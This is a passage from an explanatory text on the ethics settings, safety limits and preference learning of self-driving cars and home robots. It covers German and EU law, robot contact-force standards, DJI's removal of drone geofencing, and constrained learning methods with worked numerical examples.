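Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017, took a position between these. It said that no programming for genuine dilemmas can be beyond ethical question. It prohibited any distinction based on age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and any offsetting of one victim against another. But it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. Its members could not agree on how these statements fit together. The rule against sacrificing people who don't help create the risks would protect the passer-by whom the car kills in the first situation under all three modes of the knob, at least if that person is just standing on the pavement.

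The legislature adopted only part of this. Since 2021, Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has required cars that drive themselves without a driver in approved areas to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must be able to do three things:

- avoid and reduce harm
- give human life the highest priority when it can't avoid harming one protected interest or another
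- refrain from weighing lives by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering someone's life

The act doesn't specify whether five lives outweigh one, and it doesn't expressly address the choice between passengers and strangers. A 2022 decree does address that choice. Under the text published by the German justice ministry, when the car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, protecting those people may not rank below protecting the occupants. The clause was nicknamed the "Mercedes rule" after a company representative said that self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants first.

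An egoist setting would therefore be unlawful in these cars, while an impartial one would comply with the clause. The clause also seems to allow an altruist setting, because it sets only a minimum level of protection for people outside the car, much as a speed limit lets drivers go slower. But an altruist owner may be carrying a child who never agreed to the sacrifice, and the decree also gives the highest priority to everyone's safety, including that of occupants. An altruist setting is easiest to defend when the only person in the car is the adult who chose it.

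### Between a truck and a cyclist

A common objection is that these dilemmas are too rare to matter. A car that can see people clearly enough to compare their lives could usually have braked earlier, and few drivers ever face such a choice. Lin replies in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that physics makes some crashes unavoidable, and that bad weather, misaligned sensors and bad luck will cause others. This shows that dilemmas can happen, but they may still be too infrequent to justify a dedicated setting.

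A better reply is that cars weigh people against each other all the time. Krügel and Uhl argue that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone intends it, so braking doesn't avoid the question. Consider a car that passes a cyclist on its right while a truck approaches on its left. Moving left gives the cyclist more room and brings the passenger closer to the truck. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a billion such passes lead to these deaths:

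| Path | Passengers | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truck | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Closer to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 6 |

An impartial car moves toward the truck. A car set to value its passenger's life at more than twice the cyclist's moves toward the cyclist, and over a billion passes, two more people die than with the impartial car. No single pass looks like a dilemma, but the calculation is the same as for the ethical knob, with tiny probabilities instead of large ones.

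*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that scores each possible path on several measures, including total risk, protection of the worst-off person, equal treatment and a limit on the risk to any individual. The weights given to these measures can follow regional guidelines. They act as an ethics setting even if the owner cannot change them.

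Makers could also favor passengers without giving owners a setting to choose. Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case from a 2019 paper by Bonnefon and colleagues in which two companies both sell cars that eliminate 80 percent of deaths. For every 100 people who would have died without these cars, 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians still die with the first company's cars, compared with 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second's. Buyers would prefer the second company, and both could truthfully advertise the same overall safety record.

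Personalization could shift the risk just as quietly. Many people dislike driving beside trucks. If an owner nudges the wheel to the right whenever one approaches, a car that learns from corrections may start leaving trucks more room. On an empty road this only makes the owner more comfortable, but if there is a cyclist on the right, it moves the car closer to the cyclist. That has the same effect as turning the knob toward egoist, although the owner was never asked about the cyclist.

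## Setting limits for robots where no traffic code applies

Traffic law governs how a car passes a cyclist, but no comparable rule covers how fast a robot may carry a hot pan past a dinner guest. The most dependable starting point for setting such a robot's limits is how hard it can hit someone.

A robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 60 kg robot has 7.5 joules at 0.5 m/s and 30 joules at 1 m/s, about what a 3 kg weight gains by falling 25 centimeters and one meter, respectively. An owner who doubles the speed because the robot seems slow therefore quadruples the energy with which it could hit a visiting child.

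The child and the robot have to absorb less of this energy if the child can move. If the robot hits a 15 kg child standing in open space, it pushes the child along, and the two have to absorb only 1.5 joules at the lower speed and 6 at the higher one, though the child may also fall. If the child is standing against a wall, they have to absorb the full 7.5 or 30 joules.

Engineers often limit the force of a contact instead of its energy. If the robot's padding and the child's body together compress like a spring, then

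peak force = speed × √(stiffness × effective mass)

The effective mass is 12 kg when the child is in open space and 60 kg when the child is against the wall. Suppose the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimeter and the limit, for illustration, is 280 newtons. In open space, the robot would hit the child with 274 newtons at 0.5 m/s, which is within the limit, and 548 newtons at 1 m/s, which exceeds it. Near a wall, it would have to slow to 0.23 m/s to stay within the limit. To offer the 1 m/s setting in open space, a maker can make the contact about four times softer or build a lighter robot. Neo, a humanoid home robot for which the company 1X began taking orders in October 2025, weighs about 30 kg.

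A robot can also avoid contact by stopping before a person reaches it. Suppose someone walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows at 1 m/s², gently enough not to spill what it carries. If it is moving at 1 m/s, it has to start reacting when the person is 2.6 meters away, but at 0.5 m/s, 1.3 meters is enough. The owner can therefore use the faster setting in an empty house without endangering anyone. In a kitchen 3 meters across, the robot would have to slow down almost whenever someone came in, and it would have to detect a child crouching behind a counter.

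On a pavement, almost everyone a robot meets is a third party. Some places regulate delivery robots, but the rules can be loose. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. A robot at both limits has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, 120 times as much as the home robot at 1 m/s. A customer can reasonably choose when and where dinner arrives, but has no more right than an impatient driver to choose how fast the vehicle moves around pedestrians.

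### What the robot standards fix

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main technical standards for robot safety. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers personal care robots, mainly mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots (which support a person's own movements) and robots that carry people. It sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and the information given to users. A replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was in its approval phase in mid-2026. It extends to service robots in homes and businesses, and bases safety requirements on the conditions in which robots and people touch.

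Factory robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the 2025 edition incorporates a previously separate specification on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people instead of operating behind a fence. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists a new test for the maximum force that robots in one of the standard's two classes can exert.

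Contact between robots and people in shared workspaces is subject to limits on force and pressure. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, force usually matters for broad contact, such as with a padded arm, and pressure for sharp edges. A push of 100 newtons exerts 10 newtons per square centimeter when spread over 10 square centimeters, but 1,000 newtons per square centimeter through an edge of 0.1 square centimeters. A speed that is safe when a robot holds a sponge may therefore be unsafe when it holds a knife, so a user's speed setting shouldn't carry over from one task to the other.

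A home robot would need lower limits than a factory robot, or limits that assume a child is present until the robot has good evidence otherwise. A factory can train the adults who work near a robot and keep everyone else out, but in a home, a toddler's head may be level with the robot's tray.

Within the contact limits, users can still adjust much of a robot's behavior, such as how it hands over a cup, how close it waits, and whether it announces itself before entering a room. Some of these choices can annoy or frighten other people, but the harm is usually slight and temporary.

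### Behavior that changes after sale

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on machinery. Under the regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this prohibition expressly covers the machine's learning phase. These provisions come close to stating the rule pieced together for cars in earlier sections.

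Under the regulation, an operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts or cleans the machine, so this includes an owner who changes a robot's speed. A guest within the robot's reach is an "exposed person", whom the regulation protects whether or not the guest consented.

Read literally, the prohibition could rule out almost any adjustment, since any extra speed might contribute to an injury. A more workable reading is that the maker must assess the whole range of settings it offers, including the fastest, and block everything outside that range.

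Machines whose behavior evolves must meet further requirements. They may not act beyond their defined task and movement space, so a robot that has learned to fetch laundry quickly may not start carrying kettles unless that is also part of its task. People must also be able to correct them at all times. The risk assessment must cover hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the behavior. The prohibition on hazardous changes applies whether or not anyone intended them, although a maker might argue that the risk assessment need not cover unintended habits.

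Outside assessment is compulsory for only six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two cover self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A person detector that keeps learning after sale would fall under these. Software that learns how quickly its owner likes the table cleared probably would not, provided it can't affect the safety limits. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to keep the software that learns owners' preferences separate from the software that handles safety, which also makes the limits easier to check.

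Some home robots may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes many household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules. The radio rules have no minimum voltage, so even a battery-powered robot with Wi-Fi could be excluded if it counts as a household appliance.

### When people in the room disagree

The example so far has included only one owner and one guest. A household may also include a housemate who hates the noise and a care worker for whom the kitchen is a workplace. The care worker can't easily leave and is around the robot every working day.

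*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of a robot in this position. Each person, or principal, has preferences that the robot can't see directly. The robot watches what people do, infers what each of them wants, and chooses the action with the highest total payoff. The paper also mentions an egalitarian alternative, in which the robot chooses the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible.

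Suppose the robot is carrying hot pans and the four people would score its two speeds like this:

| | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 8 | 5 |
| Housemate | 8 | 5 |
| Care worker | 7 | 5 |
| Guest seated beside the route | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 21 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 5 |

The total and average scores are both higher at the faster speed, because three people's small convenience outweighs one person's risk of a burn. Adding more hungry diners would make the guest's position worse. The egalitarian rule protects the guest here, but only if everyone is honest. If the owner pretends the slow speed is unbearable and the robot infers a score of 0, the lowest score at 0.5 m/s becomes 0 and the robot speeds up.

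Exaggeration is a general problem. Suppose a robot averages the speeds that two people demonstrate. The owner wants 0.9 m/s and the housemate wants 0.5, so honest demonstrations produce 0.7. If the owner demonstrates 1.3 instead, the average rises to 0.9. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for one common way of learning from demonstrations, a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading demonstration. They also apply the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem that, if people's preferences can take any form, a procedure nobody can manipulate must leave the choice to one person, restrict it to two outcomes, or pick at random between procedures of those kinds.

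The proposed remedy is for robots to learn from demonstrations whose results matter to the person giving them. An owner who has to carry the pans at 1.3 m/s during the demonstration is less likely to exaggerate. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is always the best strategy when people care more than M times as much about the results of their own demonstration as about what the robot does afterward. On a scale of 0 to 10, that is more than ten times as much. This condition is hard to meet for a home robot, which may act for years on a one-minute demonstration.

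Speed is an easier case than most, because people usually have one favorite speed and like others less the further they are from it. If a robot takes the median of three people's stated speeds, none of them has a reason to exaggerate. If they want 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the median is 0.7, and it stays there even if the third person claims to want 1.3. But if two people want a dangerous speed and the third is in the robot's way, the median is dangerous too. Honest reporting doesn't protect a minority, and the robot may not even consider the preferences of a guest who has just arrived.

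A guest is safer if the robot first rules out every action that breaks a safety limit for anyone present, then weighs preferences only among the remaining actions. Exaggerating a preference can then affect comfort but not whether someone gets burned. For comfort, it often makes sense to follow the preference of the person most affected. For example, how near the robot comes to a housemate should depend on that housemate's preference, even if someone else paid for the robot.

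Under the Machinery Regulation, when a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. The same principle would suit a home, where one person at a time could direct the robot but anyone could stop it. If a machine has modes that need different protective measures, the regulation also requires a selector that locks in each position or another method that restricts some functions to certain operators. This requirement could keep a visiting child from switching on a faster mode.

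### A no-fly zone becomes a warning

Standards and regulations tend to build limits into the machine, but in 2025 the Chinese drone maker DJI removed one from its drones in the United States. Since 2013, its drones had used geofencing, which compares a drone's position with a map of restricted areas. Pilots who wanted to fly in a no-fly zone, such as one around an airport or prison, had to ask DJI to unlock it. On 13 January, DJI replaced these zones with "enhanced warning zones", where the app warns the pilot but no longer blocks the flight. DJI said this places "control back in the hands of the drone operators" (DJI, 2025).

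DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible and had never made geofencing mandatory, relying instead on measures such as Remote ID, a signal that works like a license plate. DJI's old map didn't always match that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, including rescue services, who had instant approval through the FAA's automated system still had to wait for someone at DJI to review their request. The company said a similar change in Europe in 2024 had brought no evidence of increased risk, but it gave no figures.

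The delay to rescue services is the strongest of these reasons, because a limit that grounds a search drone can lead to a death. But it supports a faster override and does not obviously justify removing the barrier. DJI could have used the FAA's map and let the FAA's approval unlock the drone automatically. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had recommended linking the two systems, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. They had also found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorized flights unless it imposed strict restrictions.

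Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change and wrote that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) points to a gap in the company's reasoning about Remote ID. Pilots can turn the signal off on drones lighter than 250 grams, so those drones can now fly with neither automatic geofencing nor Remote ID.

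The old barrier was imperfect too. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* notes that pilots could get around it with an unlock code or a hack. On 9 January 2025, four days before the change, a small DJI drone hit a plane fighting the Palisades wildfire in Los Angeles and put it out of service. Courthouse News reports that the pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the geofence and it had failed. If that account is right, a limit that people trust can do harm when it fails, so a maker who keeps one has to keep it reliable.

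ASSURE's FAA-sponsored *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) predicted that removing the barrier would probably increase flights into protected airspace. Its data ended before the change. Even before the change, the researchers could match only 32 percent of 376 flights near one Indiana airport to an automated approval, though some of the others may have had permission by another route.

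The later figures don't show a clear jump. Drone Industry Review (2025), a fairly weak source, reports 411 incursions near American airports in the first quarter of 2025, up from 327 a year earlier. But Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives 320 sightings for the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the 327 from before the change. The headline's doubling is largely seasonal, since the second quarter had 601 sightings in 2026 and 617 in 2025.

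Sightings are also a poor measure of drone flights. Pilots miss small drones and report some that aren't there. The FAA found no evidence of an unauthorized drone after one report near Newark in June 2026. Wildfire figures are also inconclusive. *Busy airspace*, a US Forest Service article (Avitt, 2026), reports 218 drone sightings over fires in 2025, but 184 of them were at two Los Angeles fires that started before DJI changed its system. So neither the prediction of more incursions nor DJI's reassurance has much support yet. DJI nevertheless began extending the change to its remaining markets in November 2025 and planned to retire the unlock service in early 2026 (DJI).

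The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to aircraft, but one of its principles is useful for judging this decision. A manufacturer must first design hazards out, then add protective measures against those that remain, and only then rely on informing users. DJI replaced a protective measure with a warning that the people in the plane never see.

### When the user depends on the robot

Someone who can't lift a spoon and eats with the help of a robot arm has a much better claim to control its pace than an owner who wants a robot to clear the table faster. The user bears most of the risk, and the benefit is large. If a meal takes 40 mouthfuls, waiting 45 seconds for each instead of 30 adds 10 minutes, or more than 180 hours a year at three meals a day. The user can't make up that time the way an impatient driver can by leaving home earlier.

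Disability advocates use the phrase "dignity of risk" to mean that a person who is never allowed to take risks loses part of an ordinary life. A maker that locks a feeding robot at its gentlest speed decides for the user whether to take a risk. Where it applies, the Machinery Regulation gives users some support, because its ergonomic requirements include allowing for differences in operators' strength and stamina and avoiding a work rate set by the machine. Some hard limits should still apply, such as a cap on the force of a spoon against the teeth, since few users would want more force for its own sake.

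A robot that treats every push on its arm as a correction may learn from a tremor or a spasm. Asking the user to confirm a change before the robot stores it would help, as long as confirming doesn't take more effort than the change saves.

The person who pays for a feeding robot may not be the person it feeds. A care home, for example, could want faster meals so that one robot can serve more residents. The resident then bears the risk of a choice that benefits someone else, much as a pedestrian does when a driver chooses a fast profile. Any lock on the speed control should prevent staff from raising the pace without the resident's agreement, but let the resident slow or stop the robot at any time. If a resident can't understand the choice, someone who doesn't gain from a shorter meal should decide for them.

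A disabled user's claim is weaker when the risk falls on others, but it doesn't disappear. A robotic wheelchair and its rider might weigh 170 kg together, and at 2 m/s they carry 340 joules, four times as much as at 1 m/s. People in a crowded corridor have good reason to object to the higher speed. They have less reason to insist on 1 m/s if they walk at 1.4 m/s themselves, because that limit would deny the rider a pace everyone else takes for granted. Steel's argument about unequal burdens supports the rider here, though it gave little support to an impatient driver. A shared limit close to walking pace would respect that argument, provided the chair can stop for someone who steps out of a doorway.

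A robot that lifts someone from bed to chair raises the same conflict. The person being lifted may want to move quickly while a care worker's hands are still under the sling. The worker should be able to slow the lift until their hands are clear, and after that the person in the sling should set the pace.

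## Building the limits into software that learns preferences

A patient lift that slows down until the care worker's hands are clear has to put the worker's safety ahead of the speed the patient prefers. Programmers can build that priority into the software in two ways, which produce very different results once the software starts to learn.

They can subtract a penalty for harm from the user's score:

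choose the behavior x with the highest U(x) − P(x)

Here U(x) is the behavior's value to the user and P(x) is the penalty. Or they can apply hard constraints first and consult the user's preference afterward:

choose the behavior x with the highest U(x), among those where g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0 and so on

Each g measures how far a behavior goes past one limit, so 0 or less means that it complies.

Suppose a fast lift is worth 6 points more to the user than a slow one but endangers the worker's fingers. If the software subtracts a 5-point penalty for the danger, the fast lift still scores 1 point higher, and the robot uses it. A constraint against endangering the worker rules out the fast lift no matter how much the user values speed.

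A penalty of 100 would prevent this violation. But if the software multiplies the penalty by the probability of harm, a 5 percent chance of injury brings it back down to 5. A penalty that was large enough might also become too small as the software learns the user's preferences. In the earlier lane-change example, one answer from the user raised the weight on time by half.

Constraints are cruder than penalties in one respect. A minimum distance of 1 meter forbids 99 centimeters but makes 101 centimeters no worse than 3 meters, whereas a penalty can keep favoring extra room. A maker can combine the two by forbidding anything closer than 1 meter and applying a penalty that shrinks as the distance grows beyond that.

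### Safety as one term among three

*Drive My Way*, from March 2026, uses the penalty design. It is an end-to-end system, in which a neural network turns camera images into steering and speed. When the system learns to follow instructions such as "I'm late for work", its training score is

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) stays above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term is 1 at the preferred speed and falls as the car's speed moves away from it. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within set limits.

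One version of the reward formula fixes the weights at 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. Suppose the car is closing in on a slower vehicle. If it continues smoothly at the preferred speed, it breaks the safety threshold but still scores 0.65. If it brakes hard, it gets the safety score but loses the comfort score and perhaps half the efficiency score, for a total of about 0.53. Continuing therefore earns the higher reward at that moment. Training adds up rewards over a whole drive, so a later crash may lower the total enough to reverse the result, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

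In the full version, a language model proposes weights and thresholds to suit the user's instruction, within upper bounds for each style, and experts then review them. An aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency and loosens the threshold for time to collision, so it changes both how much safety counts relative to efficiency and what qualifies as safe.

In simulation, the full version succeeded on 67.4 percent of test routes under aggressive instructions and 71.6 percent under conservative ones. With fixed weights, both figures were about 71 percent. The researchers ended a route at the first collision, but routes can also fail for other reasons, so the full version's four-point difference may not come entirely from collisions. Even under aggressive instructions, the full version did slightly better than the system it was built on, which succeeded on 65.8 percent of routes.

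*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) presents a benchmark for personalized end-to-end driving and concludes that the field still lacks a general framework for safe and efficient personalization.

### Ranking the rules

Hard constraints can't determine which behavior to choose when every available one breaks a constraint. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from the self-driving company nuTonomy that avoids this problem by ranking the rules. Each rule scores how badly a behavior violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. The score could be the seconds spent above a speed limit or, for a rule about harm to people, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

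A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. Behavior x is at least as good as behavior y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. When the rules are ranked in a single list, the car compares two behaviors on the top rule and moves down the list only to break a tie.

In the example of the broken-down van from the discussion of traffic rules, suppose avoiding collisions comes first, staying behind the solid line second and saving the user's time last.

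| Behavior | Collision | Crosses the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 0 | 0 s |
| Go around the van | 0 | 1 | 2 s |
| Wait behind it | 0 | 0 | 60 s |

The car waits, and would wait even for an hour. If a regulator adds a rule against blocking the road and ranks it above the rule against crossing the line, the car goes around. An impatient user can't make the car do this, because avoiding delay stays at the bottom of the list.

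Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the lowest level never reverses a preference that the existing rules have settled. A maker could therefore give each user a personal rule at that level. Censi and colleagues also suggest letting the car learn details such as its minimum clearance from obstacles, with safety rules ranked above what it learns. They write that this never compromises safety, "not even with adversarial data", but that holds only for dangers the higher rules cover. If the top rule forbids touching a cyclist and the car learns the clearance from its owner, it could learn to pass cyclists 20 centimeters away.

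The higher rules also need a point at which a behavior is good enough. If the top rule required minimizing all risk to others, two behaviors would almost never tie, so the user's preference would almost never count. A rule that gives every clearance above 1.5 meters the same score, 0, leaves the user some choice.

### Removing unsafe actions during the drive

A maker can also put a filter between the learning software and the controls. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, built one at the Honda Research Institute for turns at junctions without signs or signals. The learning software could make the car wait or pull out at one of three rates of acceleration. Before the software chose, a prediction module projected the positions of all the cars until the turn was complete, with a margin of error that grew over the projected time. The module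 then removed every acceleration that would make the car's projected area overlap another car's. If none remained, the car waited.

The researchers trained one version to keep as far as possible from other cars and another to make other cars brake as little as possible. Each version completed 20,000 simulated turns in training without a collision. The researchers then tested the distance-keeping version on a real car at a T-junction in California.

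The filter stays the same when the preference it restricts changes, which suits software that learns from its owner. But its guarantee is only probabilistic. The researchers calculate that the chance of another car straying beyond a margin of k standard deviations is at most 1 ÷ (2k²). At their target of six standard deviations, this upper limit is 1.4 percent per car, or 5.6 percent with four cars nearby. The true chances are probably much lower, but the calculation depends on other drivers behaving roughly as they have in the past.

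A filter is also easy to use at a junction because the car can nearly always wait there safely. On a motorway, a car with no permitted action left can't simply stop, so its maker has to choose another fallback, such as braking gently in its lane.

### Writing rules about time

Some limits apply to a stretch of driving instead of a single moment. For example, a car has to stay off a crosswalk until the pedestrian has left it. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing rules about measurements that change over time, such as position and speed. It combines simple conditions using operators such as "and", "always", "eventually" and "until".

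Karagulle and colleagues used signal temporal logic in 2023 to learn preferences safely. A rule in this language gives each trajectory, the record of a car's positions and speeds, a number called its robustness. The number is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin by which it does so. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. If a car drives at 48, 45 and 49 km/h where the limit is 50, its margins are 2, 5 and 1, so its robustness for "always at or below 50" is 1. If its top speed is 53, its robustness is −3.

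To personalize the rule, the method multiplies the margins by positive weights that it learns from the user's choices. For example, it could score three approaches to a crosswalk by how many km/h the car stays below a speed limit and how many meters short of the crosswalk it stays.

| Trajectory | Speed margin | Distance margin | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with speed weight at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
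| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, B scores highest. A user who prefers A cares more about a slow approach than about extra distance, and halving the speed weight puts A first. A smaller weight makes speed matter more because the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, and lowering the speed weight makes the speed margin more likely to be the smaller one.

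Trajectory C ends half a meter onto the crosswalk, so its distance margin is negative under any positive weight. Its score is the smaller of its two weighted margins and is therefore negative too. A and B score above 0 whatever the weights, which means a safe trajectory always outranks an unsafe one. If the user says they prefer C to A, no weights can reproduce that answer, and the method looks for weights that match as many of the other answers as possible.

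### At the stop sign and the crosswalk

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with simulated driving at a stop sign and a crosswalk. With the symbols put into words, the rule for the stop sign is

eventually always (short of the sign and speed = 0) and always (speed ≥ 0)

The car has to stop before the sign, stay stopped and never roll backward. The margin for the condition "speed = 0" can never be more than 0, so even a perfect stop would not get a positive score. The researchers replaced that margin with plus infinity when the car is stopped and minus infinity when it isn't. The other margins then determine how lawful stops rank.

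The rule for the crosswalk is

always: if (a pedestrian is present and the car is short of the crosswalk), then (the car stays short of it until the pedestrian is gone, and speed ≤ limit)

For each scenario, eight people aged 25 to 35 chose the one they preferred from each of 50 pairs of lawful trajectories. The method learned from 35 pairs and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. They tried finding the weights in two ways, by testing 1,000 random sets and by adjusting the weights gradually. For comparison, they used two standard methods with no built-in rules: a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how likely a person is to pick one option over another, and a support vector machine, which sorts examples into classes.

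| Correct predictions on new pairs | Stop sign | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rules, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted rules, gradual adjustment | 72.4% | Too slow to finish |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The built-in rules therefore did not reduce accuracy. Some of the errors came from the participants, who answered the stop sign questions twice and didn't always give the same answers.

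The safety test used one participant's data and 100 new pairs of trajectories, each with one that obeyed the stop sign and one that didn't. The weighted rules chose the lawful trajectory every time. The Bradley-Terry model chose it in 40 percent of pairs and the support vector machine in 31 percent, both below the 50 percent expected by chance. These two models were trained only on lawful examples, so their training didn't teach them to avoid unlawful ones.

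The mathematics guaranteed the perfect score. The other methods' scores are more informative about the problem, since a car that learns from a careful owner also sees few violations. When the researchers added 50 lawful-unlawful pairs to the training data, the Bradley-Terry model rose to 87 percent and the support vector machine to 100. Examples can therefore teach the rule, but they do not guarantee that the software will follow it in the next case.

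In an implementation, gradual adjustment needs smooth approximations of "smallest" and "largest", and the researchers note that making these smoother can also weaken the guarantee. For example, an approximate minimum that blends a speed margin of 10 with a distance margin of −0.5 could be above 0.

### Finding the best weights

Random search may miss the weights that fit a user best. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, found a way to search for them exactly. The difficulty is that the unknown weights multiply one another when one operator sits inside another. Logarithms turn those products into sums, which standard optimization software handles much better:

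log(weight × margin) = log(weight) + log(margin)

Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the method first removes every part of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the final score. Removing these parts does not change the score. For example, if "eventually" chooses the larger of 3 and −1, no positive weight on the −1 can make it the larger number.

The new version also learns from rankings and demonstrations. It converts a ranking into pairs, so an ordered list of 20 trajectories supplies 190 comparisons. Given demonstrations, it searches for weights that give those trajectories high scores.

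In one test, a simulated robot had 10 seconds to visit either of two areas and another 10 to reach a third, while avoiding a forbidden square. The method learned from five pairs of routes, and reversing the preference in one pair changed the robot's route. The other test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The method learned what a strong race looks like from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 results, then ranked the drivers in the 2025 race. Without the cars that failed to start or finish, it ordered 92.9 percent of pairs correctly in the training races but 81.7 percent in 2025, slightly below the 82.5 percent average for random search. With those cars included, it scored 85.3 percent in 2025, compared with 78.8 percent for random search. A closer fit to past choices doesn't always predict new ones better, which would matter for a car with only a week of its owner's driving to learn from.

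Both versions still need an expert to write the rules. The 2025 paper expresses the hope that language models will translate plain descriptions into formulas. That would save work, but the guarantee covers the formula as written, so someone would have to check that the formula matches the description's intended meaning.

### A gate that opens when risk is low

RESPOND, the highway agent that learned a "Sporty" style from about 20 decisions, restricts when preferences apply. Chen and colleagues calculate a risk value from 0 to 1 for the vehicles around the car, based on how far their zones of risk overlap with its own. The gate uses the larger of two of these values:

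risk level = max(front risk, rear risk)

If the level is below 0.75, the agent may follow the user's style. At 0.75 or above, it reuses actions that have proved safe or chooses from a set restricted by rules.

The paper's scale labels values from 0.66 up to 0.99 "Danger", so the agent can still follow the user's preferences in the lower part of that range. The gate also ignores vehicles to the side. RESPOND can block lane changes toward an occupied lane, but the paper describes that check as a branch separate from the personalized one.

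In four-lane simulated traffic, the standard agent averaged 61 km/h and completed every 30-second run without a collision. In Sporty mode it averaged 70 km/h and collided in 20 percent of runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the mode captures the user's intent "without critically compromising safety", which is hard to reconcile with that collision rate. The rate is equivalent to about one crash every 3 kilometers, so the simulator is far harsher than a real motorway, but both modes faced the same traffic settings.

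A likely reason is that the gate checks the risk before an action but not the risk that follows from it. Accelerating toward a distant truck is low-risk when the agent chooses it, but by the time the risk reaches 0.75, the car may be going too fast to recover. The Honda filter partly avoids this problem by projecting each action forward until the turn is complete.

### How much room is enough

Someone has to choose the limits in each of these designs. One of the best-known formulas for following distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) presents RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

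The formula assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. The car behind may keep accelerating until it responds, and then brakes at some guaranteed rate. The minimum gap is

gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × f)

where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, b is its guaranteed braking and f is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes and the third gives its braking distance. The last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is 0.

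Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond. Before braking, the rear car covers 15.25 meters and reaches 31 m/s. The front car needs 56.25 meters to stop.

| Guaranteed rear braking | Rear car's braking distance | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 120.1 m | 79.1 m | 2.6 s |
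| 6 m/s² | 80.1 m | 39.1 m | 1.3 s |
| 8 m/s² | 60.1 m | 19.1 m | 0.6 s |

At 30 m/s, a user who prefers a 2-second gap wants to stay 60 meters behind the car ahead. That is 19 meters too close if the maker assumes that its own car brakes at 4 m/s², and 21 meters more than necessary if it assumes 6 m/s². If the maker assumes that its car brakes as hard as the one ahead, even the 0.7-second gap of a busy motorway counts as safe.

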